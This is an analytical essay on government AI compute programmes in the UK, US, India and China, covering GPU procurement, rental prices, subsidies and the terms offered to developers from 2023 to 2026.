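British ministers had commissioned advice on computing before ChatGPT existed. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), published that March, found that the country's researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100s. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer had about 14,000. The review recommended establishing a national AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 of the best accelerators by the summer. It also warned that large systems take a long time to buy and build, and suggested renting from commercial clouds in the meantime.

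The government announced £100 million for the new resource that month. In August The Next Web's *UK commits £100M to secure AI chip components* (2023) described negotiations with Nvidia for up to 5,000 chips. Pascal gives a price of $300,000 to $380,000 for a server with eight H100s, so £100 million would have bought only about 2,700 to 3,400 chips, even if none of it was spent on a building to house them.

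At its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, the government tripled the budget to £300 million, including £225 million for Isambard-AI in Bristol. The resource also included Dawn, a machine in Cambridge with about 1,000 Intel chips.

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol got the project. At the start of July 2023, officials asked supercomputer operators who could host a large AI system within twelve months. The university was already building a smaller supercomputer in a prefabricated data centre in a car park on the edge of the city, where it had up to five megawatts of power available. It proposed a system with 3,000 chips. The government asked for the largest machine that five megawatts could support and announced the award on 13 September. The university signed a contract with the manufacturer, HPE, in mid-October.

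HPE and Nvidia fitted in 5,448 GH200s, each of which combines an H100 with an ordinary processor. The power supply, not the shortage of chips, therefore limited the size of the machine. Britain also seems to have paid roughly the going rate. The £225 million works out at about $50,000 a chip, including the data centre, and Cheah puts the cost of installing an H100 at $50,000 or more.

This was very fast by the standards of government procurement. In *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the UK government promised that both machines would be running from the summer of 2024. Dawn was due within two months of the announcement, perhaps because Intel's chips were in much less demand than Nvidia's. But in April 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues still expected it to enter full service later that year.

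Isambard-AI came in two parts. The first, with 168 chips, arrived in March 2024 and opened that summer. In April, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the other 5,280 chips to be in service by the end of the year, but builders had only just started on the groundwork. The government launched the full machine on 17 July 2025, 21 months after the contract and about a year later than ministers had promised.

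The first part did less computing than its opening date suggests. According to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025), almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours between the start of 2025 and June. Its 168 chips can supply about 600,000 GPU-hours in five months, though other users may account for some of the difference. At the on-demand prices of the time, the projects' GPU-hours would have cost at most $300,000, or about $5,000 per project.

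### Who may use Isambard-AI, and on what terms

More than 80 teams had applied by the time the full machine opened, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. Researchers and small and medium-sized companies could apply. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, sets out three routes to access. The last two columns of the table below convert the limits into the number of chips that could run continuously and into rent at the July 2025 on-demand price of about $2.63.

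| Route | Main users | Limit | Chips in constant use | Rent saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | First-time users from universities, industry and elsewhere | 10,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | 5 | $26,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing a product | 20,000 GPU-hours in 3 months | 9 | $53,000 |
| Innovator (closed to applications in January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours in 6 months | 11 to 34 | $131,000 to $394,000 |

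Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and the support must comply with subsidy law. The general terms don't require a safety test, equity or the release of a model. The government could hardly have demanded much, because the awards are so small. A company that could rent chips elsewhere would have refused the largest Innovator award if the conditions cost it more than about $400,000. For Rapid Access the limit would have been about $53,000, which might pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time.

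The government could have required users who wanted larger amounts of public compute to show that they would use it responsibly or submit to outside review, as GovAI (2023), a research centre on AI governance, proposed. The published routes do have tiers, but these differ mostly in project size and type of applicant.

Safety conditions would have had little effect anyway. At the speeds used earlier, 150,000 GPU-hours amount to about 2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/400 of California's threshold for a frontier model. A review could still catch a dangerous project in, say, biology, where a small model might do harm, but it would not have covered the models that worried the government at Bletchley Park.

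For those, ministers gave priority access to their own Frontier AI Taskforce, which was to study the risks of the most advanced models. This required no bargaining, but it met only part of the need. Evaluators can use a supercomputer to experiment on models they already have, but they still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one.

A frontier developer may well have wanted Isambard-AI in the summer of 2023. Inflection had used about 3,500 H100s to train a model comparable to the one behind the original ChatGPT, and the British machine would have been about 50% larger than that. But Inflection expected to have 22,000 H100s by that December. By late 2024, according to Cheah, the largest developers had outgrown clusters of about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, and were building their own. The full Isambard-AI was too small for them when it opened, and the programme's routes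 offered at most a few dozen chips at a time.

Bristol describes users working on medical imaging, computational chemistry and similar subjects. One of the larger efforts is BritLLM, a University College London project to build open language models suited to British needs, so a condition requiring open release would not have burdened it.

### The American pilot and its donors

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF) to launch the National AI Research Resource pilot within 90 days. That was too little time to build a supercomputer, so the pilot had to use existing computing resources. The NSF ran it with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations.

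FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* reported that Nvidia pledged $30 million over two years, including $24 million in computing time, and that Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI added $1 million in credits for its models. Together, the computing time and cloud credits were worth about a sixth of the funding for Isambard-AI.

It is hard to say how many chips the pledges represented, because a company that donates computing time also sets the price at which it values the gift. Nvidia's $24 million would have paid for about 490 H100s for two years at the one-year contract price of early 2024, about $2.80 an hour, but fewer than 240 at SemiAnalysis' composite price of $5.78. Either number would have been useful to universities but trivial for a company that wanted 10,000 chips.

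The first 35 projects got their awards in May 2024. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*, all of them would use government-funded machines, 27 on systems that the National Science Foundation pays for and eight on the Department of Energy's, which included Summit.

Summit opened in 2018 and uses V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. A researcher told Pascal that the V100 does not support the number format that makes large models reasonably easy to train. Commercial developers waiting for H100s in 2023 would not have wanted V100s, which is partly why the government had capacity to offer at short notice.

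The companies' donations became available through the second call for proposals, which opened the same month. By then one-year H100 contracts cost $2.20 to $2.50, and the worst of the shortage had passed. The pilot worked quickly from that point. Under the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, researchers who applied by the 15th of a month could expect an answer by the end of that month, and awards lasted a year.

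The terms were light. Applicants had to be based in the United States and work for a university, non-profit body, public agency or small company. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they were also expected to have their own funding for the research itself. The first call favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, but this preference did not require developers to change how they worked.

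Frontier developers did not need to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were partners in the pilot, and donors set some of the conditions. OpenAI's credits, for example, were for research on AI safety, according to the IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. Such conditions are probably good for research, but they don't restrict what the donor does.

The pilot was popular all the same. The organisers had hoped to support up to 400 projects, and by September 2026 NSF counted more than 800. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) helps to explain the demand with a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Lower rental prices do little for researchers who have no money to rent GPUs, so academic demand could stay high even when GPUs were plentiful. Officials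 could therefore learn very little from that demand about what a company would accept in return for chips.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), and is now becoming a permanent programme. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with its counterpart in Texas. The money pays for the organisation, user support and coordination between the suppliers of computing power. The programme will still depend on what federal agencies and companies contribute, so in a shortage its managers may have to ask donors for chips that paying customers also want.

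### Chips ordered in a shortage can open in a surplus

Isambard-AI's timetable and the rental market moved in opposite directions:

| Date | Isambard-AI | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Review recommends at least 3,000 accelerators | $2.70 to $3.40 |
| October 2023 | University signs the contract with HPE | $2.65 to $3.30 |
| Summer 2024 | First 168 chips open; ministers' original date for the full machine | $2.15 to $2.45 |
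| July 2025 | Full machine opens | $1.70 to $2.00 |

At the midpoint price of late 2023, renting all 5,448 chips for a year would have cost about $142 million. By the time the chips became available, the cost had fallen to $88 million. The rationing premium had probably fallen further, because developers could by then rent H100s from many companies without much of a wait.

The year's delay is not the main reason, because contracts would already have been 23% cheaper than when the university ordered the machine even if it had opened in the summer of 2024, as ministers had promised. Small customers could rent for even less. In August 2024, Cheah was finding H100s at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. To have the machine running in the autumn of 2023 after 21 months of construction, the government would have had to sign at the beginning of 2022, before ChatGPT was released or Nvidia had announced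 the H100.

Bad luck played a part, but orders placed in a shortage also tend to arrive together. When rents are high, many companies buy chips at once. None of those chips are available for months, so rents stay high and more companies order until the deliveries start. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. Their traditional example is pig farmers, who all breed more pigs when pork is expensive and then sell them at about the same time, a year or so later. Cheah blames delayed H100 shipments from 2023 for part of the glut in 2024. A government that reacts to the same shortage orders at about the same time as the companies, but it is likely to be among the last to finish because it usually has to approve a budget, choose a site and run a tender first.

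Most of Isambard-AI's delay seems to have come from construction. A startup ordering 5,000 H100s in August 2023 would have had them all within about six months, in a data centre that someone else had already built. Isambard-AI's first 168 chips arrived about five months after the contract. That is close to what a startup could expect, so it doesn't suggest that Nvidia moved the government up the queue. The chips were running two weeks after their prefabricated data centre reached the site, but the remaining chips needed a new data centre beside it.

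A government that wants to respond quickly might therefore do better to keep a site ready, with power, cooling and planning permission, than to keep a stock of chips. An empty site costs money to maintain, but unlike chips it does not become obsolete in five years. Bristol won the project largely because it happened to have such a site. With a site ready, the government would only have to wait for the chips, perhaps for six months in conditions like those of 2023. At that pace, chips ordered in July would have arrived just before the shortage ended.

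The government could also have rented chips, which the review had suggested as a stopgap. If it had ordered 5,000 H100s from a cloud company in July 2023 on a one-year contract, it might have had them by January 2024, when startups were still signing expensive contracts. The rent would have been about $130 million, nearly half of what the government spent on Isambard-AI, and it would have lost the chips after a year. The order would also have lengthened the queue for everyone else, including the developers whose cooperation the government wanted. But with 5,000 chips to offer, the government could have asked a startup for more than a promise to work in Britain.

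Buying was still reasonable for researchers. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the full cost of Isambard-AI at more than £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff. If the chips are busy 80% of the time, that comes to at least £1.31 to £1.57 per GPU-hour, or about $1.65 to $2. This looked cheap in late 2023, when the contract price was about $3. By July 2025, a private cloud would have charged about as much per hour as Isambard-AI cost.

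## 2024 and 2025: falling rents and subsidised chips in India and China

H100 rents fell through most of 2024 and 2025. During that time, India began assembling a pool of subsidised AI chips, which it now counts at more than 38,000, and Chinese local governments backed data centres that then struggled to find customers. Both countries had chips to offer when developers with money could rent them elsewhere without much of a wait.

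### Why rents fell

The best-known explanation came in October 2024 from Cheah, whose own business gains from cheap chips. Cheah blamed several things that happened at about the same time.

Many of the chips that buyers had ordered in the rush of 2023 arrived together, when some of the buyers no longer needed them. A startup that had signed for three years at $3 or $4 an hour might finish training its model early and be left with a cluster it had largely paid for. Cheah found that such owners and tenants typically had 8 to 64 spare servers. A neocloud has to recover what it paid for its chips, but a tenant that has already paid its rent is better off accepting $1 an hour than leaving the machines idle. These sellers undercut everyone else to be sure of finding a customer.

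Startups had also largely stopped training models from scratch. Meta's Llama 3 and other models with downloadable weights were good enough that most companies preferred to fine-tune one, training it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning usually takes a single server and rarely more than four, while training even a small model from scratch takes 16 or more. Cheah guessed that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still wanted 16 or more servers for training, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size. The comparison is loose because one team can fill several clusters, but it helps explain why large blocks of H100s became hard to rent out whole.

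Meanwhile, the largest developers were leaving the public clouds for their own clusters, which freed the capacity they had been renting. They were also competing for new chips, so the net effect on rents is less obvious than Cheah suggests. Customers who only wanted to run a model had cheaper choices than the H100, such as Nvidia's L40S, which offered a third of the performance at a fifth of the price.

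Cheah also calculated how the fall in rents affected the return on buying H100s to rent out by the hour. Cheah assumed that each H100 would cost $50,000 to install and be rented out for every hour of a five-year life, with the rent falling gradually to half its starting level. On those assumptions, a starting rent of $2.85 an hour would return barely 10% a year, about what the stock market might have returned, and the buyer would lose money if the rent started below $1.65.

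At the lower threshold, the rent falls from $1.65 an hour to half that, averaging about $1.24. Over the 43,800 hours in five years, that brings in roughly $54,000 per chip, which leaves $4,000 for electricity and cooling. But no provider keeps every chip rented all the time. If chips are rented for 80% of the hours, the opening rent would have to be about $2.06 to break even.

By October 2025 on-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour to rent, and most one-year contracts were below $2. A company that had bought H100s at Cheah's price a year earlier was probably earning less than it had hoped, and may have been losing money until rents recovered in 2026. Cheah advised against buying new H100s, with a few exceptions. One was for buyers whose customers need chips in a particular country, which is the usual argument for a national supply.

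### How far rents fell

The two prices often used to summarise this period, $8 falling to $2, were for different products. Cheah's article made them famous. Desperate founders paid $8 in 2023 to get H100s at once. The $2 was a resale price, and the lowest offers, at $1 to $2, came from August 2024 auctions of rentals lasting only days or weeks. Someone who wanted a thousand connected H100s for a year could not have rented them at either price.

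SemiAnalysis publishes several series that each follow one kind of price through the period:

| What is compared | Earlier price | Later price | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year contract | $2.65 to $3.30 (second half of 2023) | $1.45 to $1.95 (October 2025) | 43% |
| On-demand rental | $3.90 (second quarter of 2024) | $2.20 to $3.00 (October 2025) | 33% |
| Composite index | $6.62 (second half of 2023) | $2.84 (October 2025) | 57% |
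| Rush rental against resale | $8 (2023) | $2 (2024) | 75% |

The on-demand series starts in spring 2024, after the worst of the shortage, so it misses the first part of the price decline. The contract series is the best guide for a developer that needs a cluster. Its midpoint dropped by about a third between late 2023 and the end of 2024, and by another 15% in the next ten months. In the third quarter of 2024, when the auctions were attracting attention, a one-year contract still cost $2.15 to $2.45.

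Hyperscalers cut their posted prices later, and all at once. Amazon charged about $12 per GPU-hour for on-demand H100s until June 2025, when it cut the price by 44%, to about $7. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives hyperscalers the most weight, fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July, while the midpoint of the one-year contracts fell only from $1.95 to $1.85. Amazon's cut probably explains much of the larger fall in the index, but it made little difference to developers who had been renting from neoclouds at a fraction of the price.

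A 43% fall in rents still matters for a government with chips to lend, because free access then saves users 43% less rent. Queues also shortened, and the rationing premium for a few thousand H100s was probably close to zero in 2025.

### India's tenders

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹104 billion, or about $1.2 billion. One of its aims was to make 10,000 GPUs available to Indian companies, universities and public bodies. The government asked private cloud companies to supply them. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the first tender. Ten companies quoted an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest quote became the programme's price, and the other bidders could join if they agreed to match it. The agreements ran for three years, with an option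 for a fourth. The government would also pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

The ministry published each winning bid next to a "market price". The table compares some of its H100 figures with SemiAnalysis' ranges for the same quarter, at ₹86 to the dollar:

| H100, per GPU-hour, January 2025 | Winning bid | Ministry's market price | SemiAnalysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On demand, single chip | ₹170 ($1.98) | ₹480 ($5.58) | $2.70 to $3.00 |
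| On demand, in a server of eight | ₹170 ($1.98) | ₹1,401 ($16.29) | $2.70 to $3.00 |
| Twelve months, single chip | ₹130 ($1.51) | ₹352.50 ($4.10) | $1.80 to $2.10 |

On the ministry's figures, the discount is 65% for a single on-demand chip and 88% for the same chip in a server of eight. The market price used to calculate the 88% discount is higher than even Amazon's posted price at the time. Compared with SemiAnalysis' midpoints, the bids were about 30% below the market price on demand and 23% below it for a one-year rental. The auction secured good prices, but most of the advertised discount came from the choice of market prices for comparison.

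The second tender, which the ministry described in *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), brought the on-demand bid for an H100 down to ₹153. The 40% subsidy reduced that to ₹92, or $1.07, which is the user's price that ministers gave parliament, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. A private on-demand H100 cost $2.50 to $3.00 in that quarter, so an Indian user saved about 60%.

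Ministers more often quote an average of ₹65 an hour. This average covers every type of chip in the pool, including some far weaker than an H100, so it is not comparable with the $2.50 to $3 an hour that the government's Press Information Bureau gave as the global cost.

Companies offered more than 18,000 GPUs in the first tender, but in March 2025 the government's reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, counted only 14,517 at the lowest-bid rates. The May tender took the total to 34,333, and by March 2026 IANS (2026) reported 38,231. All these figures count chips that companies had committed to supply. Under these tenders the government owned none of the chips and had no duty to find customers for them.

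### What the model builders gave in return

The Mission also invited proposals to build Indian AI models, and this is where it attached real conditions. By the end of April 2025 it had received 506 proposals. The first four winners were all startups:

- Sarvam AI would build an open model with 120 billion parameters (weights) for public services.
- Soket AI would build an open model of the same size for defence, healthcare and education.
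- Gnani AI would build a 14-billion-parameter voice model that works in several languages.
- Gan AI would build a 70-billion-parameter model that turns text into speech.

The call required models trained on Indian data and suited to Indian languages and needs. The government would release support in stages as developers met agreed milestones. Developers kept the intellectual property. In Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*, ministry official Abhishek Singh said that developers could sell their models but the government could use them freely for the public good.

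On safety, the ministry asked applicants to comply with India's data-protection and information-technology laws and to provide a plan to reduce bias. It announced an AI safety institute on the same day, but its selection criteria did not include letting the institute test a model before release.

Sarvam received by far the most computing power of the first four, so its terms are the best test of what India could ask for. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*, it got 4,096 H100s for six months, or close to 18 million GPU-hours, and a subsidy of ₹987 million (about $11.5 million). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the full cost at ₹2.47 billion ($29 million), or nearly the ₹139 per GPU-hour that the first tender set for six-month rentals.

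The subsidy is exactly 40% of the cost, although the same article reports that model builders could get 100%. If Sarvam paid the other 60%, its bill was about $17 million. Renting the same hours at the typical one-year contract price would have cost about $35 million, so the offer saved it roughly $18 million. If the government eventually covered everything, Sarvam saved about $35 million. Sarvam could have rented elsewhere, so it would probably have turned down the offer if the attached conditions had cost it more than it saved.

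The main condition was equity. Under the call for proposals, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, the government might later take shares through mechanisms that both sides agreed on. It received compulsorily convertible debentures from Sarvam, a form of debt that must turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reported in June 2026 that these would probably become 1% to 2% of the company, in a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion.

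A stake of that size is worth $15 million to $30 million. The subsidy was $11.5 million and the whole rental bill was $29 million, so the government seems to have received shares worth roughly what it put in, or somewhat more. This looks like an ordinary investment paid in GPU-hours. A venture fund could have given Sarvam cash on similar terms, and Sarvam could have used it to rent H100s. The shares are a better deal for taxpayers than a plain grant, but they are not evidence that owning or subsidising chips gave India any special power over the company.

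Open release is harder to judge. The ministry was calling Sarvam's model open source in May 2025, but that summer the entrepreneur Paras Chopra and others complained that a taxpayer-funded project was staying closed. Pratyush Kumar, one of Sarvam's founders, replied that the company was giving up equity in exchange for computing power, which suggests that Sarvam did not think it owed the public the weights as well. Soon afterwards Sarvam promised to release the models under permissive licences, and Singh confirmed that all government-sponsored models would be public. Public criticism seems to have influenced Sarvam's promise at least as much as the contract did. Sarvam had also released the weights of earlier, smaller models, so it probably gave up less by making the promise than a company that depends on a closed model would have.

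Most of the other conditions required developers to do what they already planned. Startups that specialise in Indian languages do not need an incentive to work on them. Neither does BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, which won the biggest award, ₹9.88 billion ($112 million) for open multilingual models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. India used its money to choose among more than 500 applicants, and it could have done the same with cash grants instead of chips.

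ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists models released by Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and a video company, Avataar. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, a little short of the promised 120 billion, and NVIDIA describes both of Sarvam's new models as open.

The government could not, however, steer Sarvam afterwards. In November 2026 the company announced a service for running open-weight models, including several from China, and critics asked whether a company with subsidised GPUs should be building a business on foreign technology. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that the question is fair but argue that the larger fault lies with a policy that backs a few companies without developing an industry around them. By the time of the announcement, Sarvam's six months of H100s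 were long over, and the government's 1% or 2% of the shares gave it little say.

### Idle chips and a five-year purchase

While model builders competed for awards, much of the pool went unused. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) reported that only a fifth of the GPUs on the programme's portal were in use. A few months earlier, the portal had shown more than half as assigned. Both figures could be right, because a user can hold an allocation for weeks before the machines are set up or the work is ready. telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow approvals and users who were short of money. Even with a 40% subsidy, a university department has to pay the other 60%, which it may not be able to afford.

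Use grew slowly. IANS counted 190 approved projects that March, including 78 from government bodies, 76 from startups and other small companies, and 27 from universities and researchers. By August there were 237, with 9.3 million GPU-hours between them. This total must exclude the model builders, since Sarvam alone had almost twice as much. It would keep the 38,231 chips busy for only ten days, and it averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project. At 2025 prices, a project of that size saved at most about $66,000 in rent, so the government could not have asked for much in return.

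The bids kept falling even after chips had become scarce elsewhere. telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reported in April that the lowest bid for a B200 had dropped from ₹323 to ₹290.70 an hour, a little over $3. Some bidders doubted that anyone could keep supplying chips at that price. By the start of December the main B200 indexes were all above $6.60, so a company bound to the Indian rate was charging at most half the going price.

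The suppliers asked for permission to sell abroad. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), officials agreed in October, citing low demand in India. The companies may sell to customers anywhere at commercial rates until Indian demand picks up. They are unlikely to give up their foreign customers at that point, at least while those customers pay twice as much.

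Under the latest tender, which covers 10,000 new GPUs, the government will instead buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as people apply. That is 438 million GPU-hours, or 47 times what it had approved for the 237 projects. At ₹115 an hour, the average of the lowest bids in the early rounds, this would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the Mission's whole budget. The actual price depends on the mix of chips. Officials gave examples ranging from ₹57 an hour for an older Intel chip to ₹168 for an AMD chip.

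For the first time, India will own computing time that it can withhold or give away with conditions, regardless of what other customers offer the suppliers, but it will also bear the loss if nobody wants the chips.

There does seem to be some demand. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), published two weeks later, quotes founders and investors who describe waits of three to six months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani of Juspay, a payments company, wanted to spend more on GPUs but could not get them. One investor said startups often have free cloud credits in their first year, so their difficulty is access rather than price.

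Companies in India are queuing for GPUs while most of the public pool sits idle, probably partly because many of them want to buy chips rather than rent them. Lalwani's company runs open models on its own chips so that its costs do not rise with use, and a rationed rental from a government portal is a poor substitute. The pool also contains many kinds of chip, and it has included capacity that a supplier had promised but not yet provided. Slow approval would put off anyone in a hurry, so until India fixes that, its programme will be worst at reaching the developers with the most to lose from waiting.

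### China's empty data centres

Chinese local governments had started building earlier. The research firm IDC, cited in Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack*, counted more than 200 AI data centre projects in 28 provinces and 81 cities between 2022 and 2024. The property market was in a slump, the national leadership had made AI a priority, and a data centre gave local officials a visible achievement. According to eMarketer, many of the builders had no experience with AI, and some never intended to do AI work but wanted the subsidised electricity or state-backed loans.

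MIT Technology Review (2025) followed one of the newcomers, Xiao Li, a building contractor who had moved into data-centre projects in 2023. At the peak, traders in Li's circle sold smuggled H100s for up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) each. By early 2025, enthusiasm had faded and many new buildings stood empty.

AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats an estimate from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. This widely repeated figure deserves some suspicion because it is an upper limit, applies only to new facilities and comes without a definition of "unused". A chip in a building that has not opened yet counts as unused, and so might one that a customer has rented and left idle. Only working chips without a tenant are available to developers. In July 2025 Reuters put utilisation at 20% to 30%, which is consistent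 with the estimate, but its figure also came from unnamed people.

Rents are firmer evidence. TechSpot reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. That is a 58% drop, from $4.30 to $1.77 per GPU-hour. The lower rate was just under the price of a one-year contract elsewhere at the time. A smuggled H100 bought for 200,000 yuan would have paid for itself in about nine months at the old rent and 21 months at the new one, without counting the rest of the server or the electricity.

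TechSpot adds that some operators left their facilities idle rather than run them at a loss. This is unlikely to refer to H100s. Electricity for an H100 costs about ten cents an hour, so an owner who has already bought one is better off renting it out at $1.77 than switching it off. The idle capacity was presumably in weaker chips, or in places where no customer would pay enough to make renting worthwhile.

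Location was a large part of the problem. Many of the centres were in remote provinces, where power and land are cheap. Remote centres are fine for training, which can run for weeks without anyone waiting for an answer. But after DeepSeek released its reasoning model for free in January 2025, fewer Chinese companies saw a reason to train their own, and demand shifted towards running models for users who expect a quick reply. Cheah had described the same shift in the West a few months earlier, but the Chinese centres had fewer other uses.

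China was still investing. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) forecast that the country's largest AI providers would spend heavily and that data centres would use 25% more power that year. Those companies were building to meet their own needs, in locations that suited them, while data centres owned by others stood empty.

### Vouchers and a national pool

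A city with an empty data centre is in a weak position to make demands. Sixth Tone mentions a new centre in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, that was reportedly giving free computing vouchers to local technology firms. The only condition in that account is that the firms be local. A firm already in Zhengzhou meets that condition at no cost, but a firm elsewhere would have to weigh the free computing against the cost of moving, when it could rent an H100 for $1.77 an hour without moving. Shenzhen's subsidy of up to 50% is more generous in cash terms because it supports spending the company has chosen, but its bargaining value is also limited by how cheaply firms can rent chips elsewhere.

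In Nash's terms, the city's alternative to a deal is close to worthless, because refusing a tenant leaves it with an idle machine. It may also need the tenant for reasons largely unrelated to rent, such as showing its superiors that the project worked. Vouchers may still be sensible, since idle chips cost little to lend and a few of the local firms may grow. But they gave the city almost no leverage over what developers did in 2025, when neighbouring cities had the same surplus.

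The central government, by contrast, wanted to stop the waste. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme had steered data centres towards the western provinces. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with the three state telecoms companies to connect scattered centres and sell their spare capacity through a single platform. The planning ministry was meanwhile reviewing the sector and becoming stricter about new projects. The government aimed to connect public computing power across the country, using common standards, by 2028.

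A national platform could help a centre in Gansu find customers in Shanghai for work that isn't urgent. It would also let the central government see where the spare chips are and influence who gets them, which no city can do. But it cannot combine many small clusters into a large one for training, because the centres use different chips that need different software, and the links between cities are far too slow. The target for connecting the centres was 2028, so most of that work was still to be done when the shortage began elsewhere in early 2026. Commercial progress was more visible that year, with new spot prices from Shanghai Metals Market that at least let buyers see where capacity is cheap.

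### The chips China could not get

A Chinese developer in 2025 could rent a few H100s, or a large number of lesser chips, quite cheaply. It could not easily get tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips in one place, because the United States had banned their export to China. Smugglers could supply a server or a small cluster, with no warranty and some legal risk. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

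So China had a glut of ordinary clusters and a shortage of large clusters of the newest chips at the same time. The rationing premium on an ordinary cluster was about zero, so a city's offer of one was worth the rent it saved. The premium on the scarce clusters may have been enormous, and a city that had one could have asked a developer like DeepSeek for a lot in return. Hardly any city had one, because most had bought what they could get, often before anyone knew what customers would want.

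It was the American government that had bargaining power over the best chips, although it owned none of them. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In August President Trump announced that sales could go ahead if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue, and in December he asked for 25% in return for allowing sales of the more powerful H200. H100 rents were near their lowest in autumn 2025, but the government could still demand a share of revenue because Nvidia had no other legal way to sell to Chinese customers.

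## 2026: the second shortage and the first signs of easing

In October 2025, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour, and most people in the business expected the price to keep falling. By March 2026 it had risen to $2.35, and nobody had H100s left to rent on demand. The price of the B200, one of the newer chips that were supposed to make the H100 cheap, later rose much more.

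### Why newer chips did not bring rents down

The expectation was sensible because Blackwell chips do more work per dollar than H100s. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one and rents for $4.50 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1.50 an hour for the old one. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because the analysts expected older chips to lose their value sooner.

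This reasoning works only if customers can get the new chip. Once every B200 is rented, the rent on an H100 depends on what the next customer would pay to get any work done at all. That amount rose sharply in early 2026.

Coding agents were a large part of the reason. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code breaks a big task into steps and works through them by itself, sometimes for hours. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that an engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later. By Second Thoughts' figures, the world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand still exceeded it. Anthropic had frequent outages, and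 AI companies began tightening usage limits.

SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost, so GPU rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Its staff use Claude Code heavily and the firm arranges rentals, so it may overestimate how typical its experience is. Image and video generators also added to demand.

Open models especially helped the older chips. Anyone who rents a suitable server can run a model with downloadable weights, such as GLM or Kimi K2.5. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, found that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. A company that runs the model on rented chips can produce a million tokens for $0.12 to $0.35 if it keeps the chips fully busy. At a quarter of full use, the rent would stay the same and each token would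 cost four times as much, so the saving depends on steady work.

Supply was also growing more slowly than planned, partly because of memory prices. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were four to five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new clusters because the expected rent no longer justified the investment. Blackwell clusters ordered that spring had delivery dates in June or July, and customers were already claiming most of them.

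Companies that had chips also held on to them. Keeping an idle H100 for a month cost a tenant about $1,900 at January's on-demand prices, but giving it up could mean waiting until August for a replacement. SemiAnalysis found that tenants with on-demand machines refused to give them up even after price increases. The big AI developers renewed their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market for shorter contracts. Meanwhile, neoclouds pushed up server prices by hurrying to buy before further increases.

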